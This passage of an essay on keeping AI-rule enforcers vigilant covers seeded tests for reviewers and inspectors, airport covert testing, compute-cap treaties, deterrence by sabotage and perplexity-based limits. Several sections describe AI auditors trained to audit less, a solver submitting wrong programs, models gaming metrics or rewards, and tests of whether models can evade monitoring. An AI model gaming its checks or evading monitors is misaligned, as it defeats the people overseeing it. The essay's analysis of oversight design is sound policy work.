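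Planting violations also works in the earlier inspection game, where the inspector stopped inspecting once fewer than 1% of actors violated the rules. If an overseer plants violations among slightly more than 1% of actors, and rewards the inspector as much for finding these as for finding real ones, the inspector keeps inspecting even when there are no real violations. Planted violations also make vigilant pay work again, because a lazy regulator can now miss violations even when the companies it oversees are safe.

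Rahman's scheme needs large payments if tests are rare. If the owner tests Robinson once in 10,000 checks, the payment for passing has to be 10,000 times the cost of a check. A limit on payments therefore sets a minimum rate of testing. If an auditing firm spends $50,000 on each visit to a data centre and can earn at most $500,000 extra for finding a planted violation, at least one visit in ten has to be a test. The prospect of losing future work can replace some of the money, so the scheme is more realistic for permanent staff.

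It also fails if the people involved share information. If Friday tells Robinson that he was asked to shirk, Robinson can report correctly without checking. Rahman describes payments that would make Friday willing to mislead Robinson, but Robinson could still pay Friday to tell him the truth. The overseer could also be corrupt, as Strulovici (2021) points out in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. In an AI inspection, the company that hosts a test may be the one most likely to warn the inspector, so planting tests without the company's knowledge is safer where possible.

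Finally, Friday does no work when he is asked to shirk. Rahman suggests instead asking him to do something that doesn't interrupt his work, such as changing the colour of his socks. A *seeded test* applies the same idea where real violations would be dangerous. The overseer plants a harmless violation and checks whether inspectors notice it.

### Do seeded tests improve detection?

For years, airports have used threat image projection, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear less rare and gives screeners feedback, which they hardly ever get from real threats. The technique also measures their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

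That paper also tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In its first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls. A tenth of the 250 real searches contained a T. In one version, the experimenters mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a T and showed people where it was after they responded. This raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed rare. Putting the extra searches in a single block, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

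In another experiment, people searched for two possible targets, a T and an O. Planting one letter mostly helped them find that letter. A reviewer who regularly sees planted requests for help with a nerve agent might therefore get no better at spotting a plot against a power grid. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone.

Planting a few cases may not be enough to keep enforcers alert. In Evans and colleagues' study, planted cancers raised the share of cases with cancer to only about 1%, and radiologists still missed 30% of the planted ones.

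Covert tests at American airports have found much higher failure rates. In 2015, undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, or 95%, Fortune (2015) reported. One tester set off a metal detector, and the officers who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) report that screening failed more than half the time in a later round of tests. When they asked a source whether the rate was 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark".

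The apparent fall from 95% to about 80% is weak evidence of improvement, because the tests may not have been equally hard. Both figures probably overstate how often an ordinary smuggler would succeed, since professional testers know the procedures and can target weak points. Some of the failures were due to equipment or procedures, which greater alertness would not fix. Projected images of guns in bags would have done little to prepare an officer to find something taped to a man's back.

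A test can improve security only if someone acts on the result. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, also tests its own screeners. The Council on Foreign Relations criticises how it does this and argues for independent testers. The TSA found deficiencies in its own testing in 2015, and GAO (2019), the audit office of the US Congress, warned that the TSA still could not ensure efficient progress in fixing the vulnerabilities found by tests.

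A more recent case was worse. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that undercover tests by the department's inspector general found serious weaknesses, and that investigators questioned whether scanners could detect threats hidden in shoes, which passengers no longer had to take off. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them leaders of the TSA, so the people who could have fixed the checkpoints were not allowed to see it. The inspector general issued his report in November 2025, and by March 2026 the agency had not said whether it agreed with his recommendations.

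### Harmless tests for AI rules

Several of the rules discussed earlier would allow harmless tests.

| Test | Whom or what it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add invented cases to the reviewers' queue | Reviewers | The automated monitor plays no part |
| Pose as a chatbot user who is building a weapon | Monitor, reviewers and the process for banning accounts | The model might give real help |
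| Order harmless DNA that screening should stop | DNA suppliers | The customer must not look too trustworthy |
| Train a useless model above the compute limit | Compute inspectors | Computing time is expensive |

Adding invented violations to the reviewers' queue is the easiest way to keep them alert. In the earlier example of a company with 10 million conversations a day, a single monitor sent reviewers about 10,000 flags, of which ten were real. Adding 1,100 invented cases would raise the base rate of violations in the queue to 10% and add 11% to the reviewers' work. With two monitors and about 20 flags a day, a handful of invented cases would keep the base rate high even in a month without real violations.

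Posing as a user tests the whole system, including whether anyone suspends the account. It is harder to do well because developers look for patterns of misuse over weeks or months, so a test account would have to behave plausibly for that long. The developer or outside tester would also have to avoid producing dangerous instructions, perhaps by asking about an invented pathogen or intercepting the model's answers. If the police might get involved, someone has to be able to tell them quickly that the case is a test.

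An illegal training run is easy to fake, because a run on random numbers uses as much computing as a real one but produces a useless model. An inspectorate could test its inspectors by paying a data centre to carry out such a run without declaring it, though the data centre could warn them. If the test is meant to catch careless paperwork, the inspectorate could instead alter a few records of chip sales and see whether anyone notices.

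Seeded tests also measure compliance better than the violation counts in the previous section. Suppose a developer plants 100 weapon projects and its staff find 90. If they find nine real projects in the same period, there were probably about ten. This estimate is reliable only if real projects are as hard to find as the planted ones, and users with a new trick will be harder to find.

Measuring a detection rate takes far fewer cases than proving that violations are rare. If an enforcer finds 29 planted violations in a row, its true miss rate is below one in ten with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100 takes 299 in a row.

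Tests lose their value if people learn to recognise them. If every planted conversation comes from a new account, reviewers may start looking for new accounts instead of dangerous requests. A monitor retrained on those cases could learn to do the same. Testers therefore have to keep changing their methods and use real cases where they can.

### When AI does the monitoring

Cheap automated monitoring may not make alertness less of a problem, because a small increase in monitoring can achieve nothing. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) show why in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. In their model, a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can pay to redesign the violation, and the regulator has to detect the new version from scratch.

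In the model, the firm either complies from the start, does harm until the regulator first recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. AI monitoring can move the firm from endless redesign to stopping after the first detection, but only if the regulator invests more than a certain amount. Below that amount, extra monitoring can increase the regulator's workload without reducing the total harm.

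Suppose, using made-up numbers rather than the paper's, that a firm gains 10 a month from a violation and each new version of the violation costs it 40, including the eventual fine. Redesigning is worthwhile if a version lasts more than four months on average, so the monthly chance of detection must be below 25%. Raising that chance from 5% to 20% quadruples the number of cases, from about 0.6 a year to 2.4, but the firm keeps violating. At 30%, it gives up after the first detection.

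The same threshold makes budget cuts dangerous. If the agency in this example cuts its monitoring by a third, from 30% to 20%, it loses most of the benefit of monitoring at once. Its caseload then rises, which could be mistaken for evidence that it is working well.

Firms can use AI too. If AI halves the cost of a new version to 20, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 50%. A chatbot user can reword a blocked question with almost no effort, so blocking individual questions may never reach the threshold. Suspending the account makes it harder to try again, at least until the user opens another one. Jin and colleagues also find that when there are too few people to review the AI's flags, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

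An AI monitor can also become less vigilant during training. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver model, which does a task, together with an auditor model, which checks the result. If heavier penalties teach the solver to behave, auditing mostly brings the auditor penalties for the resources it uses and for false alarms, so training teaches it to audit less. This is the inspection game again, and Agarwal and colleagues find no fixed set of rewards that reliably keeps the solver well behaved with few audits.

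They therefore changed the rewards as training went on. In their experiment, one copy of a small language model, the solver, wrote a program or declined to, and another copy could propose a test that the program would fail. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose among eight reward schemes based on how well each had been working. The share of problems for which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, the share ended at about 60%, and with the solver trained alone, it ended at 62%.

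Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may explain some of the difference. On 400 problems from another source, the solver with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed schemes. But it declined to answer much more often, and it did worse than the alternatives on the experimenters' overall measure.

The experiment also provides little evidence about rare violations. Even the best solver was wrong on 29% of problems, so its auditor had plenty to catch. The experimenters could run every program to find out which ones were wrong, whereas nobody can check every user's intentions.

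A monitor that a developer trains once and then leaves unchanged can't get worse at detecting violations in this way. The risk arises if the developer keeps retraining it on recent conversations, nearly all of which are harmless. Including planted violations in each round of training would ensure that the monitor was still rewarded for detecting them.

### Budgets, published counts, whistleblowers and second monitors

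Seeded tests can keep inspectors alert, but a legislature can still cut their jobs after a quiet year. A budget fixed for five or ten years would protect the agency against such cuts. Annual funding can also lapse for reasons unrelated to violations. In early 2026, American airport screeners went 40 days without pay because Congress had not agreed on their department's budget, and CBS News reports that more than 450 of them left. An AI inspectorate with a few dozen specialists might take years to replace staff it lost this way.

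A government could also tie the regulator's budget to the number of AI chips or developers under inspection rather than to the number of violations. But a guaranteed budget is a flat payment, and Bova and colleagues show that a flat payment gives a lazy regulator no reason to change. The government would therefore still need seeded tests or something similar. A later legislature can usually repeal a budget guarantee, though it would have to do so openly.

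Publishing the number of inspections addresses a different failure, in which companies begin to doubt that anyone is inspecting. In Lukyanov's model, that doubt can end deterrence even when the inspector is fully capable. But an agency judged by its inspection count may carry out many quick visits that find nothing because nobody looks properly. Publishing the results of seeded tests as well would make this harder to hide. The agency could also report what it learned from inspections that found no violations, such as how companies were using their chips. In the model by Che and colleagues, the value of such information keeps an inspector checking when the risk seems low.

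The agency has to be careful about what else it publishes. *Slippery Fish* (2021) describes a randomised trial of audits on Chilean vendors who were selling illegal fish. Mystery shoppers tracked the vendors every day. Audits worked less well when they were predictable or frequent, because vendors learned to get round them.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) reaches the opposite conclusion about schedules. In its model, regular inspections at known times, paused whenever the company itself reports a problem, achieve the most compliance. The results probably differ because a company in the model that falls out of compliance may stay that way until the next visit, while a vendor can hide the fish before an inspector arrives. A scheduled visit might find an illegal cluster of chips but miss a training run that started and finished between visits, so an AI inspectorate should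 keep most of its inspection dates secret.

Failed tests are harder to publish, because violators can learn from them where to try. GAO left the results of its airport tests out of the public version of its report. That is reasonable as long as the people who have to fix the problem, and someone with the power to make them act, can read the full version.

Whistleblower rewards help with violations that inspectors can't see from outside. They also avoid the main weakness of paying inspectors by bounty, which is that inspectors who catch nobody earn nothing and leave. An engineer at an AI company earns a salary either way and learns about violations in the course of the job. The rewards can therefore stay in place for years at no cost until someone has a violation to report.

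Rewards can also deter people by making them distrust one another. Rahman cites police informants in New York, who were few but left other corrupt officers unsure whom they could trust. If a secret training run needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92%. A person working alone with a chatbot has no colleague who could report them. Rewards may also attract invented or exaggerated claims, which Bova and colleagues give as another reason to avoid bounties. An agency would need enough investigators to check the claims, even in years when every claim was false.

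An independent second monitor can catch an inspector who has become lazy or corrupt. Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) recommends a new office to monitor the enforcers of American rules for technology companies. Such an office could run the seeded tests, and because it would be independent, the objection to the TSA testing itself would not apply. A second monitor that only repeats the first one's inspections may add less, because each can leave the work to the other. If each checks only a random half of all cases as a result, a quarter go unchecked, whereas one diligent monitor would have checked them all.

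The second monitor may need watching too. Strulovici models a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before and can take a bribe to stay silent. To avoid punishment, a guilty person will pay up to its full value, so the reward for reporting has to be at least that large. But a large reward tempts the monitor to make false accusations, so the punishment for those has to be large as well. The next monitor then needs an even larger reward to refuse a bribe. If investigations expose half of all false accusations, the rewards have to double at every step, and after ten steps they are about 1,000 times their original size.

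Strulovici proves that honest monitoring is impossible in such a chain if rewards have a limit and the monitors have no ethical motives. Seeded tests can shorten the chain, because the overseer already knows the right answers and doesn't need another investigator to find them. But the overseer still has to keep the tests secret and report the results truthfully, so at least one person must act honestly without being watched.

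## Could an international limit on dangerous AI stay stable for decades?

Nobody can test and replace the United States or China the way a government can test its own inspectors and replace the careless ones, so an international limit on AI depends on what countries are willing to do to one another. The two main designs are a treaty, in which countries agree on a limit and admit inspectors, and deterrence by sabotage, which requires no agreement because each country holds back for fear that rivals will wreck a project that goes too far.

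### A treaty with inspectors in the data centres

An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues describes much of the enforcement in detail and sorts training runs by size.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
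| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developer reports code and data in advance, uses only listed techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors, cameras and power meters could monitor it continuously. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a group that stayed within the chip limit could not quickly train a forbidden model. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which looks feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

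Smaller clusters of hidden chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Forbidden research may need few chips, so they would also interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

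Countries would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then physically disrupt the project. The draft presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would have to prove that a training run took place, but not its purpose.

One objection is that the treaty leaves the chips intact, so a country could expel the inspectors and start training at once. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Such a run would not necessarily produce superintelligence, but other governments would have little time to debate a response. Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling the chips and their supply chain might give a decade or more of warning. They prefer to keep the chips because people can safely use them to run existing models, and they think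 strong verification would be enough if governments had the will to enforce the treaty. Concentrating the chips in known places also makes them easier to disable.

Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous, because superintelligence could give unrivalled power to the few people who controlled it. That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming see only the risk of abuse, and ten years without superintelligence would probably add to their number.

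### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. China's survival is at risk if the Americans lose control of the AI, and China faces a rival with overwhelming power if they keep it. China would therefore rather disable the project before it succeeds. American leaders can foresee this, so they have a reason not to start, and Chinese leaders have the same reason because they can foresee an American attack.

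*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if countries do nothing else, they may by default end up threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip factories. Ideally, the threat alone persuades countries to avoid provocative projects, so no sabotage takes place.

For the threat to work, a state has to notice a rival's project and recognise that it is becoming dangerous while there is still time to stop it. This is harder than detecting a missile test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear as OpenAI's models improved. If the developer can't predict this, foreign spies will struggle to. A state could avoid this problem by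 treating every very large project as dangerous, but large data centres also run ordinary chatbots, and it can't credibly threaten them all.

The state also has to be willing to attack, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a government will take great risks when it thinks its survival is at stake. It can also start with a milder attack, since a cyberattack that spoils a training run is less likely to start a war than a missile strike. However, milder attacks are weaker deterrents. Engineers may mistake a spoiled run for a bug, so nobody learns that the rival was serious. Sabotage may also only delay a project if its owner has kept copies of its models elsewhere.

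*Superintelligence Strategy* describes ways deterrence could fail. In one of its scenarios, an American crash programme gets ahead of China without being sabotaged and keeps control of its AI, but still causes a dangerous escalation because it fails to produce a decisive weapon.

States could make the threat of sabotage more reliable by agreeing not to defend against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. An equivalent for AI might forbid burying data centres deep underground. With such an agreement, this design would begin to resemble the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also relies on sabotage as a last resort. Their treaty mainly adds a series of less drastic steps to take first.

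### After ten quiet years

Suppose that either design works and ten years pass without a known violation.

The treaty would then depend on very few payers, because its regular budget comes from the members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China. Free riding is harder with two payers than with 190, since each can see at once if the other stops paying. But the council must adopt the budget by consensus, so either country could block the inspectorate's funding. The indirect losses are larger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty gives up beneficial uses of AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. Countries would bear those losses every year, even when inspectors found nothing.

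Sabotage is easier to fund because intelligence agencies already watch their rivals for many reasons, much as the scientists who discovered the illegal CFC-11 emissions were already measuring the atmosphere for research. The ability to disable a data centre is harder to maintain than this general surveillance. The centre's owner replaces software, equipment and staff, so an agency has to keep finding new ways in, even when nothing alarming has happened there for a decade.

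Belief in the danger may fade faster than the funding. The treaty offers some protection against this, because its suggested conditions for lifting the halt concern safety research, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). A lack of violations would therefore not be enough reason to end the halt. Inspectors would also be on site every day regardless of what they found, which resembles the commitment needed in inspection games. But a new president who thinks the danger was exaggerated could still withdraw from the treaty.

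No routine activity keeps a threat of sabotage believable. Ten years without an attack could mean that the threat worked, that nobody wanted to build superintelligence, or that the state making the threat was bluffing. The treaty's overseers can test their inspectors by staging an undeclared but harmless training run to see whether they detect it, whereas a state can rehearse an attack but can't show that its leaders would order one.

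Years without detected cheating also change how governments interpret evidence. Suppose American intelligence detects heat from an unexplained building in China. Such heat is ten times as likely if the building hides a forbidden project as if it doesn't. If the Americans think there is a 20% chance that China is cheating in the treaty's first year, the heat raises it to 71%. If their estimate has fallen to 1% after ten years without detected cheating, the same heat raises it only to 9%. The lower starting estimate is reasonable only if monitors would have noticed earlier cheating.

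If the Americans would attack only when the chance that a building was dangerous was above 20%, they would attack in the first year but not in the tenth. They might be right to hold back, since at 9% about ten attacks in eleven would hit a harmless building. An inspection does so much less harm than an attack that it makes sense in both years. The option to inspect is the strongest reason to prefer the treaty to deterrence by sabotage, under which a state with weak evidence can attack, make accusations or wait, but has no agreed way to find out more.

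The treaty's inspections may not always be available, though, because the draft requires the Executive Council to approve challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) by consensus, which may let an accused member block one. Scher and colleagues intend the United States and China to keep gathering intelligence independently, so a refusal would still give them some evidence. If a guilty country is five times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 9% to 34%.

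That would be enough for an attack in this example, but leaders could respond in other ways. Scher and colleagues recognise that they might weigh the danger of a secret project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A 34% suspicion could therefore restart the race. Even certainty may not prompt a response, as the long failure to act against North Korea's nuclear programme showed.

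### Why a fixed limit wears out

A compute cap can fail even if everyone complies, because training keeps getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 / 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years, which a cap of 10^24 would allow.

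The results in the table depend heavily on the rate. Scher and colleagues use the rate in the second row, and those in the last two rows are guesses at what a treaty might achieve by restricting research.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after 3 years | Operations needed after 10 years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 2.6 years |
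| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 11 years |
| 1.1-fold | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 48 years |

The ten-year figure in the first row shouldn't be taken literally, since efficiency can't improve forever. But a cap meant to last decades needs something close to the bottom row, and companies are already doing a lot with less computing than outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. If governments had capped training at 10^26, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models legally, so states could comply perfectly with such a cap while it limited almost nothing.

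Sabotage also gets harder as dangerous projects need fewer chips. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in 2.6 years if the requirement falls sixfold a year, or in 4.2 years if it falls threefold. A state has to find a data centre before it can bomb it, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could find one that small.

To slow this trend, the treaty restricts research on better training methods, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. A halt would also end the large experiments that produce some of these gains. But a single idea can undo years of restraint. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a wave of such ideas as soon as 2027, which would make a treaty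 signed after that much harder to enforce.

The draft also allows officials to tighten the cap. The head of its technical body can do so immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This wrongly puts the burden of acting on those who want a tighter cap, because the cap gets looser every year if nobody acts. After ten uneventful years, it may be hard to persuade two governments to forbid something they have always allowed.

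A treaty could lower the cap automatically unless both governments agreed to stop. At the current rate of progress, that would help only briefly. If the cap started at 10^24 FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would reach 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP after three years, which 16 H100s can do in about three and a half days. Inspectors would have to monitor clusters owned by small companies, and eventually home computers.

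### Limiting what models can do instead

Pachocki's post proposes a different yardstick. Before a language model learns to follow instructions, its developer *pretrains* it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Perplexity* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is the average of

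−ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a 37% chance (assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula). GPT-4 reached 0.91. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after meeting a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

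Better algorithms don't weaken a perplexity limit the way they weaken a compute cap. If a new algorithm lets a company reach a loss of 0.70 with a sixth of the computing, the limit still applies because the model's loss is still 0.70.

The main weakness of a limit based on pretraining loss is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can make it far more capable without lowering the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own losses in return, but argued that a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. IT之家 reports that he compared OpenAI's models using a capability index that Anthropic calculates internally.

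| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's losses differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI in those years, because most of its progress came from later stages of training.

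Pachocki lists this weakness himself. Kaplan adds that a limit would encourage companies to rely even more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Kaplan's worries, that companies could use the waiting period to find better ways to train models.

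Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick, but might find it hard to judge a company that had honestly switched to a different training objective.

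Even honestly reported scores can be hard to compare, an objection that PYMNTS attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. This is partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 30 on a passage, they predict it equally well, but a model that splits it into 30 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 25 scores 1.2. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test. That test would have to measure loss per character or something similar.

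They are more concerned that companies could keep improving their algorithms while the limit stops them from using the improvements. A company that then broke the limit could catch up very quickly. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, after three years it could train as if it had 216 times the computing power. In the deterrence model, the gain from a violation grows every year while the sanction stays the same, so a penalty that was large enough in the first year may be too small in the tenth. The incentive to cheat would also grow under a treaty that restricted research, if some research got past the restrictions.

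Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because it would slow progress for a while and developers could amend it as they found loopholes. They would like it much more if it also restricted unused algorithmic progress and an independent body decided who was complying.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures. IT之家 lists tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors based at the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The combination would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also give a government that wanted to excuse a violation more room to argue about what the results meant.

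A limit could also apply to all of a company's work on making AI more capable, instead of to each model. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose capping the computing power that companies use for this work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let dangerous work through. Activities that use little computing power hardly count under their definition, so it wouldn't catch a researcher who worked out an idea as important as the transformer on paper, although testing the idea at scale would count.

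### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable an AI system may be. In February, 88 countries signed the Delhi Declaration, which sets out principles on transparency, human oversight and access to AI. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that the last 12, including the United States, signed only after negotiators added that the guidelines were voluntary.

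In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called for mandatory testing and asked the United Nations to consider a body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could set standards and verify compliance. The United States and China did not sign. Days later, at a summit in Washington, they set up their own dialogue on "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* objects that the two have not defined an incident, and that a private channel provides no verification and excludes everyone else. The objection about exclusion would also apply to the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which starts with the same two countries in charge. They argue that no agreement can work without both, and they leave room for other members.

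France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were again absent. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, and that Britain plans to make AI prominent in its 2027 G20 presidency. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

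Pressure for a stricter agreement is growing. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, argues that export controls and pre-release tests are far from enough, and that only an international ban would be sufficient. The political scientist Robert Trager says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for treaties on AI safety.

American fear of China is probably the biggest obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that evidence that China is behind does little to calm the fear, because people keep finding new reasons to think it is catching up. If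 Qian is right, widening the lead will not make a treaty more likely. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States would also have to give up its lead altogether.

In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of his December essay for Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes an international AI standards body, modelled on those that govern global finance. It could not stop a determined government from building superintelligence, but it could develop the shared tests and definitions that any later limit would need. Because standards go out of date, it would also have work to do even in years when nobody broke them.

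## What follows if some misuse will always get through?

If neither inspectors nor treaties can keep violations near zero for decades, governments can watch everyone far more closely or prepare to live with some misuse. Bostrom explored closer surveillance in 2019, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

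Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could build one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have found the same thing, and no government could have collected all the world's glass. Bostrom thinks it was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

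According to Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. The world is semi-anarchic because states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

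He argues that deterrence would not stop them, even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. He also suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the attackers prevents devastation only if that number lies between the old total and the new one. That interval covers about 0.3 of the six tenfold ranges, so the chance is about 5%.

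### Watching everyone

Bostrom's remedy for this kind of vulnerability is *preventive policing*, watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

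Preventive policing would also have to operate everywhere. If one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to compel every state. That governance could come from a world institution or from one superpower dominant enough to impose the system in an emergency.

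He lists several dangers but doesn't say whether any of this would be worth them. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. A bad regime that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If the chance of such a permanent capture were 0.5% a year, a made-up figure, the formula used for violations would give a 39% chance over a century.

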